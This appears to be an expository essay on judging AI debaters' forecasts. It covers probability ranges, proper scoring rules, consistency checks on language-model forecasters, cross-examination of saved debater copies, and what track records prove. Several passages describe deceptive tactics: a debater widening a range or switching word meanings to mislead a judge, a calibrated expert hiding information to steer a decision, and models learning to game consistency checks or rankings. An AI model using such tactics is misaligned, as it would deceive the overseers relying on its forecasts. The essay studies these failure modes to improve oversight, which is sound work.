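If Alice says 30% to 100%, Bob can lower the upper bound to 80% by showing that two of the other balls are white. He can reduce the lower bound to 20% by showing that one of the three "red" balls is really orange. But if he only has a hunch that the chance is 60%, he can't dispute her range, because 60% is in it. Bob must also be able to attack a range for being too wide, or Alice could always say 0% to 100% without giving any information about the chance.

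The range may be enough to settle what to do. Suppose a town can strengthen its old bridge for £1 million, which would prevent £10 million of damage if there were a severe flood next winter. The work is worth the money if the chance of a severe flood is above 10%. Severe floods came in 8 of the last 160 winters, or 5%. Alice says 3% because the town has dredged the river, and Bob says 7% because winters are getting wetter, but the work isn't worth the money at either figure.

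The records can't show whether Alice or Bob is right. If the winters are treated as independent, Wilson's formula, a standard method, gives a 95% confidence range of 2.6% to 9.6%, which includes both their numbers. But both accept that the chance is below 10%. The expected damage is £0.3 million on Alice's number and £0.7 million on Bob's, so the council should leave the bridge alone either way. To change that decision, Bob would have to defend a number above 10%, which the judge can see is outside the range calculated from the records.

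The debaters also have to agree on the threshold. If a flood would do £15 million of damage, strengthening is worth the money when the probability of a flood is above 6.7%, so it does matter whether that probability is 3% or 7%.

### Scoring a range for a quantity

Once the final bill for a bridge arrives, the council can score everyone who gave a range for it. Gneiting and Raftery described the usual rule, the interval score, in a 2007 paper on proper scoring rules. The forecaster gives a range from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome $x$ with a fixed probability $1-\alpha$. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains what makes a rule for such ranges proper: forecasters get their best average score by giving the range that they really believe has that probability. The interval score is a penalty, so lower is better:

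$$S = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-x,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(x-u,\,0).$$

The first term penalises wider ranges, and the other two penalise a miss in proportion to its size. For 80% ranges, $\alpha = 0.2$, so each £1 million by which the bill falls outside the range adds a 10-point penalty. The table gives the scores of three forecasters for two possible bills.

| Forecaster | 80% range (£ million) | Score if the bill is £5 million | Score if the bill is £5.6 million |
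|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 to 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Bob | 4 to 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Cat | 0 to 20 | 20 | 20 |

Cat's range always contains the actual bill, but she always comes last. To see why the rule is proper, suppose Alice raises her upper bound by £1 million. She loses one point for certain but avoids losing up to ten if the bill is above the original bound. She gains on average by raising it until the chance of a higher bill falls to 10%. The same reasoning applies to the lower bound, so she does best with a range that leaves a 10% chance on each side.

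Scoring a range against the actual outcome doesn't work for the number of lives that a mask mandate would have saved in 2020, because no one can observe that number. For some counterfactuals, researchers can at least compute bounds from data.

The interval score also gives absurd results for probability ranges, even if the event resolves. The only possible outcomes are 0 and 1, so a range of 10% to 30% for the chance that a bridge fails inspection always misses. The penalty is 1.2 if the bridge passes and 7.2 if it fails. A forecaster who thinks the chance of failure is 20% expects a penalty of 2.4 from this range, but can guarantee a penalty of 1 by answering 0% to 100%.

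### Why outcomes can't reward an honest probability range

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no scoring rule for probability ranges is strictly proper if the score is a single number that changes smoothly with the forecast. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster whose evidence supports 10% to 30%, and nothing more precise, would get the best expected score only by reporting that range.

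The Brier score shows why ranges are hard to score. A forecaster who says that the bridge has a 20% chance of failing gets a penalty of 0.64 if it fails and 0.04 if it passes. If the penalty for a range is the average of the penalties for its two ends, a range of 10% to 30% gets 0.65 or 0.05. This is worse than 20% whatever happens, so nobody will report the range. If the rule subtracts 0.02 to encourage ranges, the range gets 0.63 or 0.03. It is now better than 20% whatever happens, so even a forecaster with excellent evidence for 20% will report the range.

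A scoring rule could instead favour the range in one outcome and a forecast of 20% in the other. If the range's penalty is 0.60 when the bridge fails and 0.06 when it passes, a forecaster can say 24.5% and do better than the range if the bridge fails (0.57) and equally well if it passes (0.06).

Schoenfield's *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (2017) proves that, for events with two outcomes, a forecaster can never gain by reporting a range instead of a single number. Her example is a coin whose chance of heads is somewhere between 5% and 95%. Whatever score a range gets if the coin lands heads, some single number gets the same score, because the scores for single numbers run continuously from the worst possible to the best. If the range and that number scored differently on tails, one would do better on tails and no worse on heads. Schoenfield assumes that a good scoring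 rule never puts a forecast at this disadvantage if some body of evidence could justify it. The range and the number must therefore tie on tails too.

Berger and Das, in *Accuracy and Credal Imprecision*, extend the result to questions with more than two outcomes. They also find that single forecasts are certain to beat many of the ranges that defenders of ranges would allow.

### Which assumption to give up

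Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler list the assumptions that lead to the contradiction if forecasts can be ranges:

- The score is a number, and it depends only on the forecast and the outcome.
- Similar forecasts get similar scores.
- If one forecast is rational and another is at least as accurate whatever happens, the other is rational too.
- A rational forecaster regards only their own forecast as rational.

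They argue that dropping the assumption about similar forecasts does not help, because the score would have to jump almost everywhere. The philosopher Jim Joyce, who defends ranges, instead drops the assumption that the score is a number. If the bridge fails, the inaccuracy of "10% to 30%" could be the set of all Brier scores from 0.49 to 0.81. Even so, Schoenfield shows that the problem remains for ranges centred on 50%. A range of 5% to 95% is as close to heads as it is to tails, so if it were more accurate than 50% on heads, it would also be more accurate on tails, and nobody should ever say 50%. *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* argues that accuracy favours ranges only under some combinations of accuracy measure and decision rule. Joyce's proposal would not help train debaters, because training needs a single number as the reward.

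Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler give up the last assumption. They let a rational forecaster accept that other forecasts are equally good, and prove that any reasonable score then treats each range as one number inside it. If that number is the midpoint, "0% to 100%" would get the same score as "50%". They concede that such a score is useless for finding out what a forecaster believes, but think accuracy was never the reason to use ranges. Someone who has tossed a coin many times and found it fair should say 50%, while someone who has never seen the coin might say 0% to 100%. The next toss can't show that either is more accurate, but the first person has much better evidence.

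This is the most useful reply for debate, because the judge sees the evidence. The theorems rule out training debaters to give honest ranges by scoring those ranges against outcomes, but they don't rule out rewarding a debater whose bounds survive Bob's attacks. For claims that never resolve, debaters depend on the judge's reading of the evidence anyway.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, still score forecasts against the outcome, but they also involve the decision-maker who will use the forecast. They attribute the impossibility to indecision. A forecaster who believes 10% to 30% can't say which report has the best expected score, because the answer is different at 10% and at 30%. So the decision-maker first explains how they might turn a range into a decision, for example by averaging or by assuming the worst. A forecaster who knew exactly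 which method would be used could exploit it, so the decision-maker reveals only the probability of using each method and then picks one at random. Singh and colleagues show that the forecaster then does best by reporting their honest range.

A simplified version shows why this may not work for trained debaters. The council tosses a coin to pick the low or high end of the range, then gives that end a Brier score. A forecaster who accepts the council's method assumes the true probability is 10% when judging the low end and 30% when judging the high end, and so reports both honestly. But training would reward whatever scored best on average. If one in five such bridges fails, a debater does best by giving 20% for both ends, which reduces the range to a single number.

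### Does a range help the judge?

Ranges clearly help when the debaters are close together. In the debate about opening the bridge by 2030, Alice's evidence couldn't rule out anything from 22% to 35%. If she offers that range instead of 28%, Bob has no reason to argue for 35%, but he would still have to defend a forecast of 60%, which is far outside it. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler also mention cases where experts contradict each other. In those cases, a range lets the judge see the conflict that a single number would hide.

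Long arguments weaken this advantage. If twenty conditions must all hold and each has a probability between 0.94 and 0.99, the probability of the conclusion lies between 29% and 82%. That range may be an honest summary, but it is too wide to help an overseer much. It also probably understates what the debaters know, since all twenty probabilities would have to be at the same end of their ranges to reach 29% or 82%.

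A debater can also use a wide range to mislead. Suppose Bob wants the council to strengthen the old bridge. He argues that the river has changed, so only the last 80 winters count, four of which had severe floods. The rate is still 5%, but discarding the older half of the winters widens the 95% range to 2–12%. The range now includes the 10% threshold, so a council that plans for the worst will spend the money. Alice can't say that any number in his range is unreasonable, so she has to show that the older winters are still relevant, which may be difficult.

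The ends of a range may be as hard to justify as a single number. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues that ranges face the same charge of arbitrariness that led people to propose them. If nobody can justify saying 20% rather than 21%, it is unclear how anyone could justify ending the range at 30% rather than 31%. The exact end doesn't matter to a council whose threshold is 60%, but if the threshold is 30%, the debaters again have a dispute that the judge can't settle. Carr prefers a precise view on which people can be uncertain about what they ought to believe.

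A debater who gives a single number can also convey some information about the quality of the evidence by saying how new evidence would change that number. Both people in the coin example could say 50%. After ten heads in a row, the one who had tossed the coin many times should barely change that estimate, while the one who had thought every bias equally likely should raise it to about 92%.

It may be best to ask for both a single number and a range. Alice gives 5% for the flood, which the council can score along with her other forecasts as they resolve, and defends a range for the decision about the bridge. The judge then needs a rule to stop her from retreating to the range whenever Bob attacks the number. Scoring can't provide that rule if a range always scores the same as some single number, because switching between the two wouldn't change her score. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield,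 in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, see this as a defect of the usual accuracy-based approaches and develop an alternative. On their account, it can be rational to move from a range to a single number without new evidence, but never the reverse. A judge could apply the same rule to Alice, so that once she has said 5%, she needs new evidence before she can say "2% to 12%".

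## Can a forecaster be caught by its own contradictions?

The judge can object to Alice's switch from 5% to "2% to 12%" without knowing anything about floods, because they only have to compare two of her statements. Many other contradictions are also visible before the outcome is known, so Bob can look for them even when there is little evidence about a claim.

### Betting against a contradiction

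*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) gives the example of an AI forecaster that gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election. If the forecaster has to sell bets at prices that match its probabilities, a ticket that pays $1 if the Democrats don't win costs $0.40, and so does a ticket that pays $1 if the Republicans don't win. At most one party can win, so a buyer who pays $0.80 for both tickets gets back at least $1 and gains at least $0.20, whoever wins.

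A guaranteed profit like this is called arbitrage. It proves before the election that the two forecasts can't both be right, but it doesn't show which one is too high.

If the forecaster never changed its prices, the buyer could repeat the bet forever. Paleka and colleagues therefore assume that prices move as people bet, with payouts based on the logarithmic score. They measure inconsistency by the largest profit that a trader can guarantee. For a probability $p$ that an event happens and a probability $q$ that it doesn't, this is

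$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right).$$

If one of the two parties must win, forecasting 60% for each gives $V \approx 0.041$. Changing both forecasts to 50% would lower the forecaster's total logarithmic penalty by the same amount, whoever won. $V$ is larger for inconsistencies near certainty. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give $V \approx 0.010$, while 89% and 1% give 0.057, although both pairs add up to ten points away from 100%. Paleka and colleagues count a $V$ of 0.01 or more as a violation.

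Their other measure, which they call frequentist, allows for random error. A forecaster that ran 400 simulations of the world to estimate the probability of "yes" and another 400 for "no" would rarely get two numbers that add up to exactly 100%. The measure divides the gap from 100% by the standard deviation expected from such a forecaster, and a gap of more than 2.58 standard deviations is a violation. A forecast of 60% for both parties is almost six standard deviations out.

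### Ten checks and what they predict

Paleka and colleagues tested language models on questions with known logical links. They took 242 resolved questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated 1,000 more from news articles, all about events in mid-2024. GPT-4o then combined them into related questions. For example, it joined a question about a US law on AI in energy management to one about a national AI policy in Canada, and asked whether both would happen before 2028. Another model call scored whether the combinations made sense, to catch pairings of unrelated topics such as an election result and a weightlifting record, and a further call checked the logic. The forecasters then answered each question separately.

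The table lists the ten checks. The last two columns give the correlation between a forecaster's arbitrage score on each check and its Brier score. A positive number means that more inconsistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | What the probabilities must satisfy | Site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | $P(A) + P(\text{not } A) = 1$ | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of $A$ get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
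| Consequence | If $A$ implies $B$, then $P(A) \le P(B)$ | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | $P(A \text{ and } B)$ is no more than $P(A)$ or $P(B)$, and at least $P(A) + P(B) - 1$ | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | $P(A \text{ or } B)$ is at least $P(A)$ and $P(B)$, and no more than their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| And-or | $P(A) + P(B) = P(A \text{ and } B) + P(A \text{ or } B)$ | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | $P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B \text{ but not } A)$ | 0.20 | 0.63 |
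| Conditional | $P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B)$ | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | $P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A \text{ and } B) = P(A, B \text{ and } C)$ | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | $P(A) = P(A \mid B)\,P(B) + P(A \mid \text{not } B)\,P(\text{not } B)$ | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two conditional checks predicted accuracy best. They test whether a forecaster can multiply the probabilities of conditions together, as Alice did for the bridge. Several other checks barely predicted accuracy, and on the news questions, forecasters with worse negation scores were slightly more accurate.

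Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation. Paleka and colleagues compared the Brier scores with the models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam and found correlations of 0.55 for the site questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The combined arbitrage measure correlates with the Brier scores only slightly more strongly than the exam does, while the combined frequentist measure correlates clearly more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66. These results come from about a dozen forecasters built on 2024 models.

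On more than half of the pairs, even OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason step by step, broke the negation rule by at least as much as someone who gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening.

Paleka and colleagues also wrote 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union, and built 3,000 checks from them. GPT-4o failed 49% of the negation checks and 66% of the conditional ones, but only 7% of the consequence checks. Researchers can compute these scores years before the questions resolve, but they won't know until 2028 whether the scores predict accuracy over four years as well as they did over a few months.

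### Does removing contradictions make forecasts better?

Paleka and colleagues tested this with a program called ArbitrageForecaster. It asks a model a question and a related one, then replaces the answers with the consistent probabilities that a trader would move them to if they were market prices. If a model gives 70% to one wording of a question and 40% to another, the program answers 55.5%. They ran it on GPT-4o mini, applying the correction up to four times. The table shows results for the news questions.

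| Check used for the correction | Violations of that check, before and after | Brier score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 43% → 9% | 0.185 → 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 27% → 3% | 0.185 → 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 27% → 20% | 0.185 → 0.173 |

Correcting for negation nearly eliminated violations of the negation check but made the forecasts less accurate. It also more than doubled the average violation of the conditional check, from 0.062 to 0.131. The other two corrections improved accuracy a little. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't reliably make forecasts more accurate, or more consistent on checks it doesn't correct for.

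Removing arbitrage is guaranteed to improve the total score on all the related questions, but the forecast for any one of them can get worse. Suppose Alice gives a bridge a 90% chance of passing its inspection and, asked separately, a 40% chance of failing. The correction changes her first answer to 79%. If the evidence supported 90%, the correction made that answer worse by mixing in her mistake about the second question.

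*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tries to avoid this by looking at why the forecasts differ. The method runs a forecasting system on a cluster of related questions, for example whether a candidate will win by at least 1% and whether they will win by at least 5%. It then reconciles the answers using both the system's numbers and its written reasoning. The paper reports gains in both consistency and accuracy, while alternative methods traded one for the other. In debate, Bob could similarly ask Alice to explain both of her numbers, since the explanations may show which one rests on a mistake.

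Training a model on real outcomes can make it a better forecaster and more consistent overall, but less consistent on negation, the simplest check. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model, OpenForecaster-8B, on about 52,000 questions generated from news stories. The reward scored each answer separately, so training never compared one forecast with another. On the 2028 questions, the average arbitrage violation fell by 75% on the "and" check and by 67% on the consequence check, but rose by 46% on negation. Across all ten checks it fell by 15%, and the frequentist measure fell by 4%. (The paper's main text gives 44% and 19%, which its detailed results don't support.)

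Testing one rule at a time also misses some contradictions. If Alice gives each of three candidates a 40% chance of winning, any two of her numbers are compatible, but all three add up to 120%. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) therefore calculates the largest guaranteed profit from a whole set of forecasts at once, using questions about the stock market. (A Dutch book is a set of bets that is certain to lose.) Forecasts with richer logical links were more incoherent, even from models that did better on simpler questions. Passing a negation check is therefore weak evidence that a debater's long argument about a future event is consistent.

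### Asking a copy what it meant

These checks don't work on vague claims such as "the regime will face serious instability", which have no clear negation.

*Writeup* describes this problem in debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran on physics questions in 2019. A dishonest debater argued that when trapped air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases and water spills out of the tub. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but the water needn't spill. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't increase. The debater used whichever meaning suited the step under attack, and the honest debater had too little space to explain this to the judge.

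Their remedy is cross-examination:

1. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of that debater as it was at that moment.
2. Later, the opponent can ask the copy a short question about the statement.
3. The copy answers without knowing what has happened since, including which part of the argument the debate has moved on to.
4. The opponent can ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge.

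Suppose Alice wants an embassy to evacuate. She says there is an 80% chance of serious instability within a year, and that serious instability would close the airport. Bob asks a saved copy of Alice, "Would a month of protests count if the airport stayed open?" If the copy says yes, the 80% may be well supported, but it no longer shows that the airport is likely to close. If the copy says no, Alice has in effect forecast an 80% chance of an airport closure, and Bob can bring records showing that airports rarely close in such countries. If different copies give different answers, Bob shows the judge both. Without cross-examination, Alice could wait to see which half of her argument Bob attacked before choosing her definition.

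A copy can also dodge the question. Barnes and colleagues think evasive debaters should be unable to rely on any claim they refuse to commit to, because Bob can quote the refusal. They admit that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency may still beat the method. In theory, cross-examination lets debate settle a much wider range of problems, including some whose full solutions are far too long for a judge to read. Barnes and Christiano later pointed out that this result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

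Bob can also use copies of Alice to run the consistency checks. If Alice remembers saying 80% for "yes", she will say 20% for "no". Copies that can't see each other's answers can keep them consistent only if they share an underlying view or follow the same rule.

Honest forecasters also give different answers from one attempt to the next. If Bob asks ten copies of Murphy's forecasting agent the same question and shows the judge the highest and lowest answers, the two will differ by about 9 percentage points on average when the agent keeps its written record and 28 when it doesn't. Choosing which answers to show works well against a debater who has changed the meaning of a word, but it would make an honest forecaster seem to contradict itself. For probabilities, the judge should see all ten answers or their average.

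### Predicting a forecaster's next change of mind

A forecaster can also contradict herself over time. If Alice expects her forecast to rise tomorrow, she should raise it today. A rational forecaster's average future forecast therefore equals her current one. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

Suppose Alice gives a bridge a 20% chance of failing its full inspection. Engineers will first do a quick test, which has a 25% chance of finding cracks. She says she would raise her forecast to 50% if they found cracks and lower it to 10% if they didn't. These numbers are consistent, since

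$$0.25 \times 0.50 + 0.75 \times 0.10 = 0.20.$$

If she had said 60% and 30% instead, no probability of cracks would give an average of 20%. Bob can show this inconsistency before anyone tests the bridge by asking one copy of Alice what she would say after finding cracks and another what she would say after finding none. This is the expected-evidence check from the table.

Researchers can also look at many actual changes of mind and ask whether the starting forecast predicts them. *Martingale Score* (2025) does this for language models. The "prior" is the model's immediate answer, and the "posterior" is its answer after extended reasoning or new evidence. The method fits a straight line,

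$$\text{posterior} - \text{prior} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{prior},$$

and uses $\beta$ as the score. If a model's 70% forecasts rise to 76% on average and its 30% forecasts fall to 24%, $\beta$ is $0.12/0.40 = 0.3$. The model tends to end up more convinced of whatever it thought at the start, which the paper calls belief entrenchment. Anyone who knew this could have predicted the changes without seeing the reasoning, so the reasoning can't have been a fair response to evidence. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites work from the same year that found violations of a martingale property in language models and reduced them by fine-tuning the models for self-consistency.

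The test needs no outcomes, so it works for claims that never resolve. But it needs many forecasts, so it can't show that any particular change of mind was unreasonable. Random error in the first answers can also hide entrenchment, because a first answer that is too high by chance will tend to fall, which lowers $\beta$.

### Coherent and wrong

A forecaster who says 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks, as Paleka and colleagues note. Such a forecaster also passes the martingale test, because the forecasts never change. Someone who is sure of a conspiracy theory can also be consistent. If Alice gives a regime a 90% chance of falling within a year, she can give it a 10% chance of surviving and adjust every related forecast to match. Nobody can make a guaranteed profit by betting at her odds, even if only one in twenty such regimes falls.

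Training a debater against consistency checks could therefore teach it to tell a consistent false story. ArbitrageForecaster can raise consistency on a check while lowering accuracy, although it corrects a model's answers and doesn't train the model. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on their measures might learn to score well on them without forecasting any better. They suggest training against an adversary that looks for the checks a forecaster is most likely to fail. Bob already has this job in a debate, and has a reason to pick questions that Alice didn't prepare for.

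Bob's best questions link Alice's forecast to something the judge can look up. He can ask one copy of Alice how often governments in this position fall, and another whether anything sets this regime apart. If the copies answer "about one in twenty" and "nothing much", they have contradicted her 90% forecast. If the first copy instead says "about nine in ten", Alice stays consistent, but Bob can refute her with the records of past governments.

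## What does a good track record prove about a claim that has not resolved?

The judge may also have records of Alice's own past forecasts. Suppose she says that an arms treaty has a 30% chance of collapsing by the end of 2060, and Bob says 50%. The judge can't wait to find out. But Alice has already forecast 500 questions that have resolved, and events she called 30% likely happened about 30% of the time. The case for trusting her goes like this:

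1. Alice's forecasts on the resolved questions were good.
2. Those questions resemble this one.
3. There were enough of them to rule out luck.
4. Alice answered this question in the same way as the others.
5. So 30% is probably close to what the evidence supports.

Any of the first four steps can fail.

### Calibration without knowledge

Calibration alone is weak evidence that a forecaster knows anything. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a papal conclave with 100 cardinals and a separate yes-or-no question about each one becoming pope. A forecaster who says 1% for every cardinal is perfectly calibrated, because one of the 100 wins. A better-informed forecaster gives five front-runners 10% each and everyone else 0.5%, and one of the five wins. This forecaster is worse calibrated, since one in five of the 10% forecasts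 came true, but has a better (lower) mean Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099.

The first forecaster must at least know that only one cardinal will win. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can pass a calibration test without knowing even that.

Suppose Alice knows nothing about the weather and has to forecast rain every day. If she followed a fixed rule, an opponent who controlled the weather could ruin her calibration by making it rain whenever she said less than 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. So she chooses partly at random. One method is:

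1. For each number she might say (0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%), she counts the rainy days that followed it and subtracts the number she should have expected.
2. She finds two neighbouring numbers where it has rained too often after the lower one and too seldom after the higher one, or exactly as often as forecast. Such a pair always exists, because it can't rain too seldom after a forecast of 0% or too often after 100%.
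3. She picks one of the two at random, favouring the one with the smaller error.

If a forecaster has had three rainy days too many after saying 40% and one too few after saying 41%, she says 40% with probability 1/4 and 41% with probability 3/4. Rain would tend to increase the first error and reduce the second, and a dry day would do the reverse. With these weights, the two effects almost cancel, provided that an opponent choosing the weather can't see her random choice first. Over many days her calibration error falls to a small margin, which she can reduce by using finer steps between forecasts.

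Later work extended the result beyond calibration. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017), in *On Comparison Of Experts*, credit Sandroni with proving in 2003 that, without further assumptions, any test that never fails an informed forecaster can also be passed by an ignorant one. The reason comes from a game in which Alice chooses forecasts and an opponent chooses the probabilities that govern the weather. If Alice knew those probabilities, she could pass by reporting them. Under fairly general conditions, the minimax theorem then gives her a random strategy that passes no matter what the opponent chooses, even without knowing the probabilities.

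These results are less alarming for a judge than they sound. Alice's method needs feedback, so she can't use it if she has to answer all 500 questions before any of them resolves. There are also tests that an ignorant forecaster can't pass. *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that such tests must use forecasts that depend on data not yet available. A judge can get these forecasts from an AI debater by asking saved copies what they would say after various possible events.

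Other researchers relax the demand that the test never fail an informed forecaster. Stewart shows that effective testing is generally possible if the tester starts with beliefs about how the world works and accepts a small chance, given those beliefs, of failing a real expert. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) restricts the theories an expert may hold to ones that can be learned from data. The expert names a date by which they will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. An informed expert passes this test, and an uninformed one can't manipulate it.

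A calibrated forecaster can also know the truth and hide part of it. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) analyses an informed expert who wants to influence a decision-maker. The decision-maker checks only whether the expert is calibrated, so the expert can group different cases and report their average probability for each one. Suppose a town repairs any bridge with more than a 20% chance of failing its inspection. Alice knows that 20 bridges have a 40% chance of failing and 80 have a 10% chance, but she wants the town to spend nothing on repairs. She forecasts 16% for each of the 100 bridges. About 16 fail, so she is calibrated, but the town repairs none of the 20 bridges above its threshold.

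The Brier score does penalise Alice, who expects a score of 0.134 where an honest forecaster would expect 0.120. But the town can't tell that 0.134 is a poor score for these bridges unless someone else has forecast them too.

### Two forecasters instead of one

In *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008), Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that the impossibility result no longer holds when an ignorant forecaster has an informed rival. Their test multiplies the probabilities each forecaster gave to what happened, and the forecaster with the larger product wins. An ignorant forecaster is unlikely to win unless their forecasts are close to the informed one's in all but a fixed number of periods.

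*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) reaches a similar conclusion with a test called cross-calibration. If Alice puts the chance of a rise in unemployment at 40% in the same months that Bob puts it at 30%, they can't both be right about how often it rose in those months. If they keep disagreeing like this, at least one of them will fail. An informed forecaster is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the rival does. An ignorant one fails for all but a small set of possible truths ("small" in a topological sense, since there is no natural way to assign that set a probability). The random strategy that works for a lone forecaster doesn't help here, because Alice would have to stay close to Bob's forecasts without seeing them first.

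This is encouraging for debate, which always has two sides. A judge with both debaters' records should focus on the resolved questions where they disagreed. But the theorems have conditions that AI debate may not meet.

Feinberg and Stewart also show that two ignorant forecasters almost never both pass a stricter version of the test, provided they can't correlate their random choices. If they could, they could act as one forecaster and pass together. Two debaters trained from the same model may share the same mistakes without coordinating. If so, they will rarely disagree on the questions they both get wrong, and comparing their records won't reveal the mistakes.

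Track records can favour one rival over the other only if the two also disagreed on questions that have resolved. If Alice and Bob gave the same answers to all 500 earlier questions and differ only over the treaty, any test that treats them equally must result in a tie. Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove more generally that a test that never picks the wrong forecaster must sometimes be inconclusive. A judge therefore needs the option of saying that the records don't favour either side.

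### How many resolved questions does it take?

If the treaty's risk of collapse stays the same every year until 2060, Alice's 30% works out to about 1% a year and Bob's 50% to about 2%. Suppose both have used these rates to forecast whether each of many similar treaties would collapse within a year, and that Alice is right. How many of these forecasts must resolve before the evidence favours her by 20 to 1?

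Each resolved question multiplies the odds in Alice's favour by the probability she gave to the outcome, divided by the probability Bob gave to it. If a treaty survives, the factor is $0.99/0.98 \approx 1.01$. If it collapses, the factor is $0.01/0.02 = 0.5$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the average gain per question is

$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.02} + 0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.98} \approx -0.00693 + 0.01005 = 0.00312.$$

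Odds of 20 to 1 need a total of $\ln 20 \approx 3.00$, so the average number of questions is

$$n \approx \frac{\ln 20}{0.00312} \approx 960.$$

Even then, Alice has only about a 50% chance of having reached 20 to 1, because that requires nine or fewer of the 960 treaties to collapse and she expects 9.6. Each collapse cancels the evidence from about 68 treaties that survive.

The same calculation gives very different answers for other pairs of forecasts:

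| True probability | Rival's claim | Average number of questions for odds of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 116 |
| 10% | 20% | 82 |
| 1% | 2% | 960 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 9,700 |

So 500 questions are plenty to tell 80% from 70%, but too few to tell 1% from 2%. The disagreement over the treaty is large by 2060, but in any single year it is too small to settle with Alice's record.

Short contests are a noisy measure of skill, even on ordinary questions. Lu cites a simulation of a 50-question tournament in which a forecaster whose probabilities contained a lot of random error beat a perfect forecaster 24% of the time.

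These calculations also assume that the questions are independent. Paleka and colleagues point out that many questions about US politics in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 presidential election, so a forecaster could gamble on one winner and answer everything accordingly. Suppose 100 such questions each have a 90% chance of "yes" if the Republicans win and a 10% chance if the Democrats win, and the race is even. An honest forecaster says 50% throughout and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler expects 0.09 if they guess the winner correctly and 0.73 if they don't, which averages 0.41. But if ten gamblers pick sides at random, at least one will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster, so an overseer who chooses the top-ranked forecaster as a debater will almost certainly choose a lucky gambler.

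Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods, each starting from a different date, so that no single election affects every result. They also show that an average Brier score can hide a lack of skill at rare events. In their example, half the questions are coin tosses and half are events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but can't improve on 50% for the coin tosses scores 0.125. One who has no skill at rare events but cuts the score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15 scores about 0.099. The second forecaster has the better record, even though the first would give better advice about a rare disaster.

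### Most records cover only a few months

Lu's questions resolved an average of 38 days after the forecast. The IARPA tournaments that made superforecasters famous also used questions that would resolve soon. Alice's 500 forecasts are probably much more like these than like a forecast for 2060.

Forecasting gets easier as the date approaches. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) had AI agents forecast 330 events between January and March 2026 while a simulation released the news one day at a time. Every model became more accurate as the simulation went on. A forecaster can build much of a good short-range record by following the news closely, which helps little with an event decades away.

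A track record on long-range forecasts takes as long to build as the forecasts take to resolve. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so no chatbot has a ten-year forecast that has come due, and developers replace their models long before one could. Asking 960 ten-year questions at once would produce more answers, but one pandemic or war could change the answers to hundreds of them, so the judge would mostly learn how well Alice forecast one decade.

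The judge could instead use her one-year forecasts and multiply the risk over 34 years, as in the treaty calculation. This works only if the yearly risk stays the same. If the treaty depends on two governments that will both have changed by 2040, her forecast for 2060 may be badly wrong even when all her one-year forecasts are right.

### How good are AI forecasters now?

Early claims about AI forecasters were too optimistic. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that several reports in 2024 rated language models nearly as accurate as superforecasters. Critics then found that some of these reports relied on too few questions, on events the models could have remembered from training, or on search results written after the outcome.

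ForecastBench, a public test that keeps adding new questions, gave a more reliable comparison in summer 2024. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, the median public forecast scored 0.121, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.122. Lu's expert forecasters also outperformed the models, including the newer o3. She noted that the models would match superforecasters on such questions before May 2027 if their scores kept improving at the same rate, but called this a naive extrapolation.

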